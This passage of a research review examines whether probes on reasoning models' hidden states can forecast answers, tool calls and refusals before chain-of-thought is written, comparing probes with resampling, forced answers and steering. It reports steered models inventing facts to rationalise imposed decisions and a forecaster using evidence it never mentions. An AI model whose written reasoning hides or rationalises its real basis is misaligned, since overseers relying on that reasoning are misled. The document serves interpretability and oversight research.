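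A text-only baseline predicted which runs would be correct almost as well as the probe did. It used 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, and reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the probe. The researchers had decided in advance that a gap of less than 0.05 would not count as evidence that the probe was using information from the hidden states.

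### Settled but not yet decodable

Suppose a model has to add 30 four-digit numbers and choose from four possible totals. It adds them one at a time and never makes a mistake. The correct total is option C, so the resampled probability of C is 1 before the model has written anything. A probe at the same point gives each option a probability of about 0.25.

The choice of outcome categories greatly affects what we can conclude when the probe and the curve agree. If the categories were "correct" and "incorrect", the probe could forecast "correct" with probability 0.99 because the model always gets questions like this right. The probe and the curve would then agree almost perfectly, even though the hidden states might contain no information about the total.

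When the outcome is the option itself, the model may not have computed the total yet, or its states may already represent the total in a form or place that the probe misses, as happened with the single-token linear probes on DeepSeek-R1. Testing more layers, tokens and kinds of probe can reveal an answer the first probe missed, but repeated failure can't prove that the states don't contain one.

A better test is to make the sum longer. If the model computes the total only by working through the list, any probe should start to succeed later with each number added. If the model somehow computes the total in advance, probes should still start to succeed near the beginning. The restarts must also show that C is settled for the longer sums, because the curve would change if the model started making mistakes.

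On the parity questions described earlier, early forced answers were no better than chance, but every final answer was correct. The outcome may already have been settled when those early answers were forced, but sampled restarts from that point would be needed to confirm it.

An answer can also remain hard to decode until very late. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe for the final answer was at chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, but reached an accuracy of 0.857 one token before. Most of the reasoning is complete by the start of a conclusion, so answers resampled from 16 tokens earlier might well have agreed. If they did, the probe missed an answer that was already settled; otherwise, the answer was still open and the probe's failure would be expected.

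### Decodable but not settled

A model is comparing two phone contracts. It has worked out that contract A costs less per month but has not yet considered the set-up fees, which make B cheaper overall. In 55 of 100 restarts from this point, the model leaves out the fees and chooses A, and in the other 45 it includes them and chooses B. A probe gives A a probability of 0.95.

The probe may be detecting the option the model currently favours, which a forced answer measures. Or it may be detecting something narrower, such as which option the model is about to name. Just before the model writes "contract A", its hidden state must contain enough information to produce that name, whichever option the model eventually chooses.

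*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* describes a way to separate a probe's ability to predict the final answer from its ability to predict the candidate the model is about to mention. The researchers trained the same kind of probe twice on hidden states from just before the model mentioned a candidate answer, once to predict that candidate and once to predict the final answer. On one task, with models from two families, the probes predicted the upcoming mention far more accurately than the final answer. With a different model, task and method of reading the states, the final answer was the stronger signal. A probe that predicts the final answer well may therefore be detecting the next mention in one setting and something more lasting in another.

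For the phone contracts, the most useful prefixes are those where the next option mentioned differs from the one most restarts end with. A forecast that follows the next mention mainly reflects upcoming text, while one that follows the answer the model gives when forced to answer at that point probably reflects its current favourite. Either forecast can look accurate on a dataset where early favourites usually win.

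A third possibility is that the probe is well calibrated overall and this prefix is an exception. Across all the prefixes where the probe gives an option 0.95, restarts might reach that option 95% of the time on average, but only 55% of the time from a few prefixes like this one. Researchers could test this by collecting many prefixes with a 0.95 forecast and restarting the model twice from each. An average rate well below 95% would mean that the probe is overconfident in general, for example because its training questions were easier. A rate near 95% would mean that it is calibrated but can't distinguish this prefix from those where restarts reach the option more often.

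An early forecast can be right even if the leading answer later changes. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues describe two kinds of run in which the correct answer has the highest resampled probability for a time and then loses its lead. In an "escape", the correct answer leads at the start but not at the end. In a "failed rescue", it takes the lead partway through and loses it again. An accurate probe would give the correct answer a high probability while it led and a low probability afterwards.

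### Present in the states but never given

A model can give the wrong answer even though its hidden states seem to contain the right one. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, looked for such cases with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the same GSM8K problem with two prompts, one for step-by-step reasoning and one for only the answer. They copied the hidden state of a single reasoning token into the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

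Without patching, Llama answered 8.7% of problems correctly when told to give only the answer, and 84.6% when it reasoned first. With patching, it reached the correct answer on 99.5% of problems, including nearly all of those where its written reasoning had failed. Qwen reached 99.7% with patching.

These percentages count a problem as recovered if any of its possible patches works. A typical Llama solution of about 180 tokens, patched at half the layers, had nearly 3,000 possible patches. If each patch had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right answer, about 99.7% of problems would count as recovered. The patches were not independent, but a high rate by this measure is still unsurprising.

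Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether the content of the states mattered by replacing successful patches with random vectors of the same length. Only 20.7% still produced the correct answer, so the content clearly mattered for individual patches. But that rate is high enough that trying thousands of random vectors on each problem might also recover a large share of problems. The 99.5% should be compared with that share.

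Many patches may have succeeded simply by making the model work the problem out again, without transferring an answer. The model could write up to 400 tokens after the patch, and it often ignored the instruction to give only an answer. When Llama wrote out a full solution, it was correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave a bare answer. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best, although the answer is least likely to exist that early. The best single location in that quarter, used on every problem, recovered 80% of them, close to the 84.6% that Llama achieves with ordinary reasoning.

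In a second study, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the method to 25 tasks covering arithmetic, logic, common sense and language. They labelled each reasoning state by whether patching it produced the correct answer, and trained linear probes to predict the label. On held-out questions, the probes' average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. These scores pool states from different questions, and some questions have many more successful patches than others, so part of the performance may come from recognising easy questions.

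The researchers then averaged the successful states for each question and subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful ones. They turned the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt to point in the resulting direction. This raised average accuracy from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning reached 69% and 77%, and used about ten times as many tokens. On questions the models had answered wrongly with both prompts, using the directions produced the right answer 64% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen.

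Building each direction in this study required the answer key. On a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B, the successful states are the ones that make the model say B, so their average may represent little more than "say B". A useful control would be to build a direction in the same way from states that produce a particular wrong option. If the model then chose that option just as reliably, the original directions would be evidence that states can be selected to produce an answer, not that the model had solved the problem. Consistent with this concern, a single direction averaged over a whole task gave no improvement, and neither did an attempt to predict each question's direction from the prompt alone.

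For a run that ended in a wrong answer, the first step is to restart it from its own prefixes, without patching. If 30 of 100 restarts reach the right answer, the run could have given it, and the wrong answer was partly due to chance. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use the term "stochastic miss" for cases where the right answer is still the most likely one at the end of the reasoning but the run gives another. If no restart reaches the right answer, a hidden answer becomes a more interesting possibility. Strong evidence for one would be patches that work much more often than random vectors do, with the patch location chosen in advance on other questions and room for only a few output tokens.

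A probe's training labels can cause this disagreement. A probe trained on correct answers may give a high probability to the right answer in a run that is certain to end wrong. It then forecasts the run poorly, though it may be a good way to catch the error. Researchers could train a second probe on the answers that runs actually give and compare the two probes on runs that end wrong. This would show whether the hidden states represent the correct answer or the run's eventual answer more clearly.

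### Moving before or after the fork

A model has to work out the date ten days after 3 March. At token 80 it writes either "working" or "calendar", each with a probability of 0.5, and the word determines which date it will give. If it writes "working", which leads to the later date, the probability of that date is 0.5 before the word and 1 afterwards.

A single jump in the probe's forecast to 0.9 at token 79, before the software has drawn the word, could be luck. But if forecasts regularly move towards the next word before it is drawn, the likely cause is the indexing error described earlier or an input that includes later text.

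A probe can also seem early because the restarts are too far apart. If researchers restart only at the end of each sentence, they may place a change in the outcome probabilities at token 95 when it happened at token 80. A probe that moved at token 80 would then seem 15 tokens early, even though it moved at the same time as the probabilities. Restarting from every token between the probe's movement and the resampled curve's would show whether the probe moved first.

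It is easier to explain why a probe's forecast might move after the resampled curve. The outcome is settled after the word "working", but the model may not compute the date until it has counted past the weekends. In that case, a probe trained to recognise the date will move only once the model has computed it. Averaging the probe's readings over several sentences, or requiring two confident readings in a row, adds further delay.

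Researchers could measure the probe's lag directly by appending "working" to one copy of a prefix and "calendar" to another, then letting the model continue both. The lag is the number of tokens until the probe's two forecasts separate. Repeating this at many known forks, with several continuations of each copy, would show whether the lag is consistent. Because the researchers create each fork themselves, they don't have to locate it on a noisy curve.

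Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes could find the step where a run became unrecoverable. No single probe beat a simple rule that guessed a late step from the length of the run. For the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find that step did worse than this rule in all ten training runs.

The step at which a run becomes unrecoverable is hard to predict partly because of how it is defined. A success rate can fall below 10% and recover, so the step depends on restarts from later in the run, which a probe has not seen. Sampling noise also pushes the measured step later. Suppose the true success rate is 5% throughout. With eight restarts per prefix, about a third of the prefixes will have at least one success, and so a measured rate of at least 12.5%. The run will then appear to become unrecoverable just after the last of these prefixes, usually near the end. The researchers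 used 16 restarts at some prefixes, which reduces this problem, but a tendency towards late steps would still favour a rule that always guesses late.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) had more success with an easier task, which was to pick ten points that capture the overall shape of a success curve. The researchers took runs from four models on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, and restarted each run 16 times from up to 128 line breaks. They tested three ways of detecting a change:

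- a shift in the forced answer;
- a shift in how strongly each layer favours the run's final answer, which requires knowing that answer;
- the position of the hidden state along a direction learned from confident and doubtful continuations.

Each method chose ten line breaks, and the researchers connected the curve's values at those points with straight lines. The score was the total distance between these lines and the full curve. One of the three methods came first in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, ahead of next-token entropy, even spacing and a rating by GPT-5.5. The learned direction alone beat every alternative in seven of the eight.

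The margins were sometimes small, however. On GPQA-Diamond, the learned direction had an average error of 5.935, compared with 6.041 for the best alternative, a difference of less than 2%. The target curves were also noisy. At a constant true probability of 0.5, two estimates from 16 restarts each will differ by at least 0.25 about 22% of the time, and the paper treats a change of that size as a turning point in its main example. The study supports using these signals to decide where to run restarts, but they can't replace restarts near a turning point.

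### Reading the three numbers together

The table gives invented values for four prefixes from different runs. Each number is a probability for option D, and each curve value comes from 200 restarts.

| Prefix | Outcome curve | Forced answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a long sum whose answer is D | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| After a first estimate that points to D | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| After a mistake that leads to B, though D is correct | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
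| Just after a word that makes D likely | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

At the start of the long sum, the model will almost certainly reach D, but the probe can't predict this. Anyone relying on the probe would think the outcome was still uncertain. The model's answer is also near chance if it is forced to answer at this point, so the probe most likely fails because the model has not done the sum yet.

After the first estimate, the probe's forecast matches the forced answer rather than the resampled curve. The 0.38 gap between the probe and the curve is too large to be sampling noise from 200 restarts. The probe is probably detecting the answer the model would give if stopped now, and stopping the run here would remove a 45% chance that it ends in a different answer.

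In the run with the mistake, the forced answer and the restarts both show a negligible chance of D, so the probe's 0.70 for D is a bad forecast. The next step is to check how the researchers labelled the probe's training data. If they used correct answers, the probe may have detected the right answer despite the mistake. If they used the answers that runs actually gave, it probably scored this run like similar ones that ended in D.

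After the word that makes D likely, the resampled curve has moved but the other two have not. If the probe reaches 0.95 one token later, the first thing to check for is an indexing error. If it takes another 20 tokens, while the model computes what the word implies, the probe is lagging behind a real fork.

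## Evidence that outcomes can be read before reasoning starts

A probe applied before reasoning starts can use only information from the prompt. If it still predicts outcomes accurately, most outcomes must depend more on the prompt than on the random sampling that follows. Several studies from 2026 report accurate predictions from this position, and some also steer the model to test whether the information the probe detects affects the model's behavior.

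Earlier work had already found information about later text in hidden states. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) cites Pal and colleagues (2023), who showed that a single hidden state can be enough to predict several later tokens, and Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who found that Claude plans a rhyme word before it completes the line. Boppana and colleagues found that answers to easy multiple-choice questions can also be read early. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports a strong signal for Qwen3-8B's final answer before the model had written any option, but cautions that this is not evidence of when the model committed to an answer.

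Most of these studies report AUROC, which can be high even when some outcomes are still open, as the example of 100 prompts showed. Suppose each prompt is run once and the runs split evenly between two outcomes. A share $c$ of the prompts are coin tosses, with a resampled probability of 0.5, and the rest are certain. A perfect probe can misrank two runs only if both come from coin-toss prompts, so its AUROC is $1 - c^2/2$. An AUROC of 0.95 is therefore possible with up to 32% coin-toss prompts, and an AUROC of 0.997 with up to about 8%.

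### Whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied whether a model calls a tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one. They gave two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, user requests, each with a list of available tools. Some requests came from When2Call, an NVIDIA benchmark in which the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. The others came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and were either simple requests that a listed tool could handle or requests that no listed tool fitted.

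The researchers labelled each run by what the model did, and trained linear probes at several positions, each on the hidden state of a single token. Before reasoning began, the best layer's AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. AUROC was lower about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end.

They suggest that the dip occurs because reasoning introduces uncertainty. But the outcome can't become harder to predict on average, because the text at the 5% point includes the whole prompt, and an ideal predictor could ignore the new words and do as well as before. The choice of token is a more likely cause. The last token before reasoning is part of a fixed template and is the same in every run, while the token 5% of the way through could be almost any word. A probe that uses only that token may miss the relevant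 information, as Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes apparently did.

The probes' first and last readings agreed in over 80% of runs. Since the last reading matched the model's action almost perfectly, the first must have been wrong in up to a fifth of runs. The reasoning may have changed the outcome in some of these runs, while in others the outcome may have been fixed before the reasoning began and the probe failed to detect it. Running each prompt 20 times would distinguish these cases, but the paper reports no repeated runs.

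It also reports no text-only baseline, although one is especially important for this task. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, so a predictor could get those right by checking whether the list is empty. For many others, it would only need to judge whether any listed tool fits the request.

### Steering the tool decision

Like Zur and colleagues, Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector from the difference between two average hidden states. They averaged the pre-reasoning states separately for runs that called a tool and runs that did not. They added or subtracted the vector at three strengths, both while the model processed the prompt and at every token it generated. They tried to inject a tool call in 100 cases where the model had not made one, and to suppress the call in 100 cases where it had. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at the highest strength.

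| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decisions changed. This rules out the possibility that any large push would change decisions. The control may also indicate how often resampling would change a decision, but the paper doesn't specify how the steered runs were generated. If they were sampled, each one was effectively a rerun of its prompt. No changes in 100 reruns would mean that a rerun changes the decision less than about 3% of the time on average, so most of these outcomes would have been settled before the reasoning began. If the runs were decoded greedily, the control would show only that the unrelated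 vector had little effect.

Steering changed Qwen's decisions more often when the model reasoned first. On When2Call, injection worked in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without it, while suppression worked in 49% with reasoning and 18% without it. If the model had already made its decision and the reasoning had no effect on it, turning reasoning off should have made little difference. The vector acts on every token, so a longer response gives it more chances to change the text, and the altered text can then affect the decision.

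Steering also tended to change the decisions that the model had originally reasoned about for longer. In Qwen's suppression runs on When2Call, the unsteered reasoning averaged 537 tokens where steering changed the decision and 208 where it did not. The unsteered reasoning was longer for changed decisions in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, though in one it was only 1% longer. Perhaps steering works mainly on decisions that were still fairly open, which would fit Zur and colleagues' finding that steering success fell when the outcome curve did. Restarts of the unsteered prompts could test this explanation.

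In one example, a user asks the model to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. The probe gives a tool call a probability of 0.16. Without steering, the model writes that it cannot play music and declines. With steering, it reasons that the user wants to play a song and that the function controls volume, concludes that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and makes that call.

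Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared steered and unsteered reasoning and sorted the differences into six categories. They agreed on the category for 58 of the decisions changed by injection in Qwen on When2Call. In 53 of these, the steered reasoning invented facts or user intentions, and in the other five it dismissed an obstacle it had acknowledged. Suppression mostly produced hedging. For instance, when steering removed a request for a hair salon search in Pleasanton, the model deliberated at length about whether it also needed the state.

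Esakkiraja and colleagues call this rationalization. But in the injection cases, the model had originally made no tool call, often because no tool fitted or some detail was missing, so it could hardly make one without inventing a reason or a missing value. These inventions are good evidence that written reasoning can follow a decision imposed from outside, but they don't show how often ordinary reasoning follows a decision already made.

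### Yes-or-no questions

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a similar experiment on five instruction-tuned models. These models write out reasoning when asked but have not had the specialised training of reasoning models. In four separate tasks, they judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from premises (Logical Deduction), whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

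Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe's input was the hidden state at that final colon. Its direction was the average state before a final "yes" minus the average before a final "no". Its score was the cosine similarity between this direction and a new state. The researchers randomised which option was A and which was B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter. They used 500 questions per task for training and 500 for testing.

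The table gives the AUROC at the best layer. The last column shows how much reasoning improved the model's accuracy on Logical Deduction.

| Model | Anachronisms | Logical Deduction | Social | Sports | Accuracy gain on Logical Deduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.688 | 0.996 | 0.924 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.878 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.707 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 3.4 |
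| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.690 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.778 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 10.2 |

On the anachronism and social questions, very few outcomes can have been 50/50. The evidence is weaker for Logical Deduction, where Cox and colleagues suggest that models work out the answers during the reasoning. This fits the finding that reasoning generally helped most on that task. It fits the differences between models less well, because Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and had the most successful probe, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least successful one.

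The probe may also have predicted poorly because the model's answers were inconsistent. Gemma 2 2B got only 62% of the yes-or-no logic questions right, so it may have answered many of them differently from one run to the next, and no probe could have predicted those answers well. The researchers sampled at temperature 0.7 but report no repeated runs of the same question, so they can't tell whether the answer was still undecided when the probe was applied or was already settled and the probe missed it.

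They also report no text-only baseline. A text classifier could probably recognise the anachronism in one of the questions, where a soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into an iPhone. To see what the probe directions represent, they passed the directions through the model's final map from hidden states to words. For some models, the top words included "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social questions. They conclude that the probes detect general concepts that imply the answer, rather than a stored answer such as "A".

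#### Removing or replacing the reasoning

In another test, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each combination of model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, which forced the model to answer at the start of the run. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of answers changed.

The main exception was Gemma 2 9B on the sports questions, where 52% of answers changed. The probe's AUROC there was 0.956, so it predicted the eventual answers far better than the forced answers did. The method of forcing answers may partly explain this gap. With a prompt designed for answering without reasoning, the same model got 78% of the sports questions right, which suggests that the ellipsis interfered with its answers.

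They also replaced the reasoning with a slightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, this changed 52–78% of answers, even though the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. The answer could depend on what the reasoning says and still be predictable in advance if the model almost never wrote such misleading reasoning by itself, because restarts would then nearly always reach the original answer.

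#### Steering towards the wrong answer

Cox and colleagues steered the models by adding the probe's direction at every token after the prompt, on questions that the model had originally answered correctly. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length, orthogonal to the probe's direction. Strong random vectors changed up to about half the answers, as expected if the model were guessing between two options. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random vectors did for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models.

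The comparison slightly favours the random vectors, because the researchers also tested those on questions the model had originally got wrong, whose answers are probably easier to change. The steering results are therefore solid evidence that the direction affects the answer, but weaker evidence that it does so through something fixed before reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they also steered the tokens where the model writes its answer, so part of the effect may come from changing the final choice directly.

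Steering sometimes led the model to invent premises. In one sports example, it supported the steered answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises remained true, but the conclusion contradicted them. The researchers treat the invented premises as evidence that the model can still reason coherently under steering, but incoherent responses were more common. To check their judge, GPT-5-mini, they classified a random sample of 200 responses themselves. Of these, 47 had false premises that supported the answer, 40 had true premises that did not support it, and 108 had false premises that did not support it.

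The results were much weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task, steering changed a negligible share of answers compared with the random vectors. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write. This kind of steering may also be poorly suited to the model, which uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments for that reason, but their probes accurately predicted its tool calls before it began to reason.

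### Forecasts of news events

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* gets its main evidence for early answers by making a model answer without reasoning, rather than by using a probe. The study tested a 32-billion-parameter version of Eternis-Forecaster, a model fine-tuned to predict events such as where a court hearing will take place. It ran each of 302 test questions ten times normally and ten times with an empty reasoning section inserted to make the model answer at once.

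The model gave almost the same confidence with and without reasoning. The rank correlation between its average stated confidence in the two conditions was 0.90, and 0.78 to 0.87 on two sets of questions from other sources. Its forced answer matched its most common ordinary answer on about two thirds of the test questions, and on 56% and 64% of questions in the other two sets. Reasoning raised accuracy on the test set by only 1.9 percentage points.

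They conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. But the forecasts are less fixed than the small accuracy gain suggests. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and kept the same wrong answer in 72%, which implies it switched to a different wrong answer in roughly a quarter. Those switches change the outcome without affecting accuracy.

Repeated runs of the 8-billion-parameter version give similar evidence. At a temperature of 0.2, 66% of runs gave the question's most common answer, and this share fell steadily to 30% at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 1, which the researchers used elsewhere, the most likely answer to a typical question therefore had a resampled probability below 0.66. The larger model may be more consistent, but the smaller model's outcomes were mostly far from settled.

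A single pass through the model also gave the probabilities of the possible forced answers, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the frequencies in sampled forced answers. This is expected, because the samples are drawn from those probabilities. The correlation doesn't show that one pass can recover the distribution of answers after reasoning.

The single pass can still save computation. The researchers trained a simple classifier on how spread out the forced answers were, and let the model skip reasoning when the classifier's score was high enough. This saved 30–47% of tokens and kept accuracy within about one point of that of full reasoning.

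#### Probes and missing evidence

The probes in this study predicted whether the smaller model's forecast would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt. The probe the researchers chose for later use was applied near the end of the run and did no better, at 0.756. Nearly all of the signal was therefore available before the reasoning, but a probe at the end of the prompt can only distinguish between questions. The test set had ten runs per question, enough to estimate how well the later probe distinguished right from wrong runs of the same question, but the paper pools all the runs. It also reports no text-only baseline for these probes.

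The probe's main advantage over the model's stated confidence was calibration. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. With forecasts grouped by confidence, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence.

The researchers also removed one news article at a time from the prompt and compared the model's average stated confidence over three runs before and after. The average moved by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 cases, and in 107 of those the reasoning text changed no more than it would between ordinary reruns. They conclude that the model often uses evidence without showing it in its reasoning. Across these cases and others in which they added a misleading article, the probe's forecast moved in the same direction as the stated confidence 84% of the time.

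Some of the 107 cases could be noise. If the stated confidence had a standard deviation of only 0.05 between runs of the same prompt, two averages of three runs would differ by more than 0.05 about 22% of the time by chance. The observed share was 35%, so many of the apparent effects may have been unrelated to the missing article.

### What the prompt alone gives away

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states with a text-only baseline on a related task, predicting which tool a model will choose. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states at the end of two or three example prompts, then matched each new request to the tool with the most similar average. A sentence encoder, a separate model that saw only the text of the request, identified the right tool about as well. On a set of requests with ten similar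 tools, the encoder was right 75% of the time, while hidden-state matching was right 43–77% of the time, depending on the model.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether hidden states reveal the model's own choice. They shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer even though the request and the tools stayed the same. A predictor that ignores the order of the list can't tell which answer goes with which order. For Gemma 3 4B, the hidden state pointed to the answer the model gave with that order 172 times and to its answer with the other order 75 times. The counts were 76 each for Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B, which did not meet the threshold set in advance. Only Gemma therefore gave clear evidence that its hidden state contained information about its choice beyond what the request revealed.

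Steering by adding the difference between two tools' average hidden states at the last prompt token made the model name the target tool in 56–78% of 210 pairs, depending on the model. Random vectors of the same length did so in at most three pairs. In most of these tests, the model wrote the tool's name immediately, so they don't show whether the effect would last through long reasoning.

Probes can also predict things other than what the model will do. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, labelled tasks by whether a model failed them without tools. Linear probes on the state at the end of the prompt predicted this label with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Yet the models often called tools they did not need. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. A probe for whether the model needs a tool would therefore poorly predict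 whether it will call one.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained probes to predict whether the model would actually call a tool. This was easiest to predict from late layers and from tokens near the end.

### Many runs of the same prompt

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) provides some evidence that refusals can be predicted before reasoning starts. Probes for whether the model would refuse a request did poorly through most of the prompt, then improved sharply near its end. Eight continuations sampled from the same prefix also varied much less in whether they refused than they would have if each refusal were decided by a coin toss.

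Turning reasoning on nevertheless changed the majority outcome for up to 30% of prompts. An outcome can be predictable and depend on reasoning if the reasoning consistently changes it in the same way. For example, a model might always comply with a request without reasoning and always refuse it after reasoning. A probe trained on runs with reasoning could then predict the refusal perfectly before the reasoning starts.

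*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) combined repeated runs with hidden-state readings for a single question: should a user who wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away walk or drive? Driving is the only sensible answer, because the car has to be there. Across five system prompts, with reasoning on or off, Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 17 to 20 of every 20 sampled runs. The wrong answer was clearly very likely from the start, although even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true probability of 0.86.

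Reasoning showed no benefit when Jo limited responses to 4,096 tokens. It had seemed to help under an earlier limit of 1,024 tokens, with the share of wrong answers as low as 45% for one prompt, but many of those runs had reached the limit before giving an answer.

Jo read the hidden states with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's states. The outcome was close to settled at the start of the response, but the oracle could barely detect it. It answered "walk" for six of 16 runs that went on to recommend walking, compared with four of 23 cases on unrelated prompts. A difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

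Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for ten of the 16 runs that recommended walking and for five of six that recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. With so few runs, the oracle may also have been responding to the question rather than to the answer each run was about to give. Its answers depended heavily on how it was asked. When it read states that included the recommendation itself, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases if asked whether the model would say walk or drive, but in only two of 16 if asked what answer the model would give.

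## Does early decodability show an early decision?

Esakkiraja and colleagues ask whether a reasoning model thinks first and then decides, or decides first and then thinks. Their answer, like that of Cox and colleagues, is that the decision often comes first and the written reasoning then justifies it. Their evidence is that probes can read the outcome before the reasoning begins, and that steering can change it. To get from there to an early decision, the argument needs four premises:

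1. A probe can read the outcome at the pre-reasoning position.
2. The probe does this better than a reader of the same text could.
3. The outcome is already settled, so nearly all restarts from that position would end the same way.
4. What the probe reads causes the outcome.

The conclusion is that the model decided first and that its reasoning is a rationalisation. Each of the four premises has some support on some tasks, but none of these studies establishes all of them for a single task, and the conclusion would not follow from them even if one did.

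### Which outcomes a probe can read

Probes identify the answers to questions about anachronisms almost perfectly before any reasoning, but they often fail on puzzles that take several steps. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tested Qwen3.5-4B on synthetic puzzles that required following chains of rules to pick one of several candidates. The model solved 98.7% of them when it wrote out its reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt identified its answer 17.8% of the time, about the same as random guessing (18.0%).

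The researchers also trained larger probes, with up to 6.3 million parameters, on an average of the puzzle's hidden states. These probes reached up to 96% accuracy in training, but none got more than 19.3% of new puzzles right, which is some evidence against the objection that the original probe was too simple. A different kind of probe might still succeed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a small neural network predicted from the end of the prompt whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a problem at its high reasoning setting, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.64 for a linear probe.

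Cox and colleagues already accept that models may work out the answers to logic questions as they write. Failures on these questions therefore limit the claim to easier tasks but don't refute it for those tasks.

### What the text already reveals

A reader of the text could in principle always match the probe, so the practical test is whether the probe beats a good text-only baseline.

The most careful comparison is in *Why2Speak*, by Mendi and Bent (2026). They gave Qwen3-8B part of a conversation between several people and asked whether an assistant should speak now, for example to correct a mistake, or stay silent. They trained linear probes to predict the model's decision, and a simple classifier to predict it from the words of the conversation. They also fine-tuned a second version of the model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning.

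| Model and position | Probe AUROC | Text-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, before reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Reasoning model, after reasoning | 0.976 | not given |
| Direct classifier, end of prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the reasoning, the probe's lead over the text was 0.033, which is less than the reported uncertainty in either figure.

It is easy to overestimate a probe on this task. Speaking was the right choice at only about 13% of points in the data, and a probe that always predicted silence would have high accuracy, so Mendi and Bent relied on AUROC. The examples that called for speaking also came from specially written scenarios, while many of the silent ones came from ordinary dialogue, so a probe could do well just by recognising the source. To prevent this, they tested probes within one type of scenario at a time. They also chose the best layer using only the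 training data, because choosing it on the test data would have given the probe an unfair advantage over the text.

They conclude that the reasoning model forms its decision as it reasons. Probes placed a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning had AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.68, so nearly all of the rise in AUROC came in the last quarter.

The evidence that the decision forms late is less convincing than the evidence against an early one. By the end, the reasoning has probably stated what the assistant should do, so anyone who read it might match the 0.976. The text-only classifier never saw the reasoning. Each intermediate probe used a single token, which can miss information stored elsewhere. The 0.997 comes from a model whose next token is its decision, so it doesn't show that these probes could detect a decision that has to last through a long stretch of reasoning.

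The format of the conversation matters too. The main results come from three-line extracts. On full conversations, the pre-reasoning probe had a modest lead over the text, and Mendi and Bent limit their claim accordingly. Someone who believes in early decisions could also reply that the model can't do this task without reasoning. When it had to answer at once, the original Qwen3-8B spoke in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, and in 23.2% when it reasoned first.

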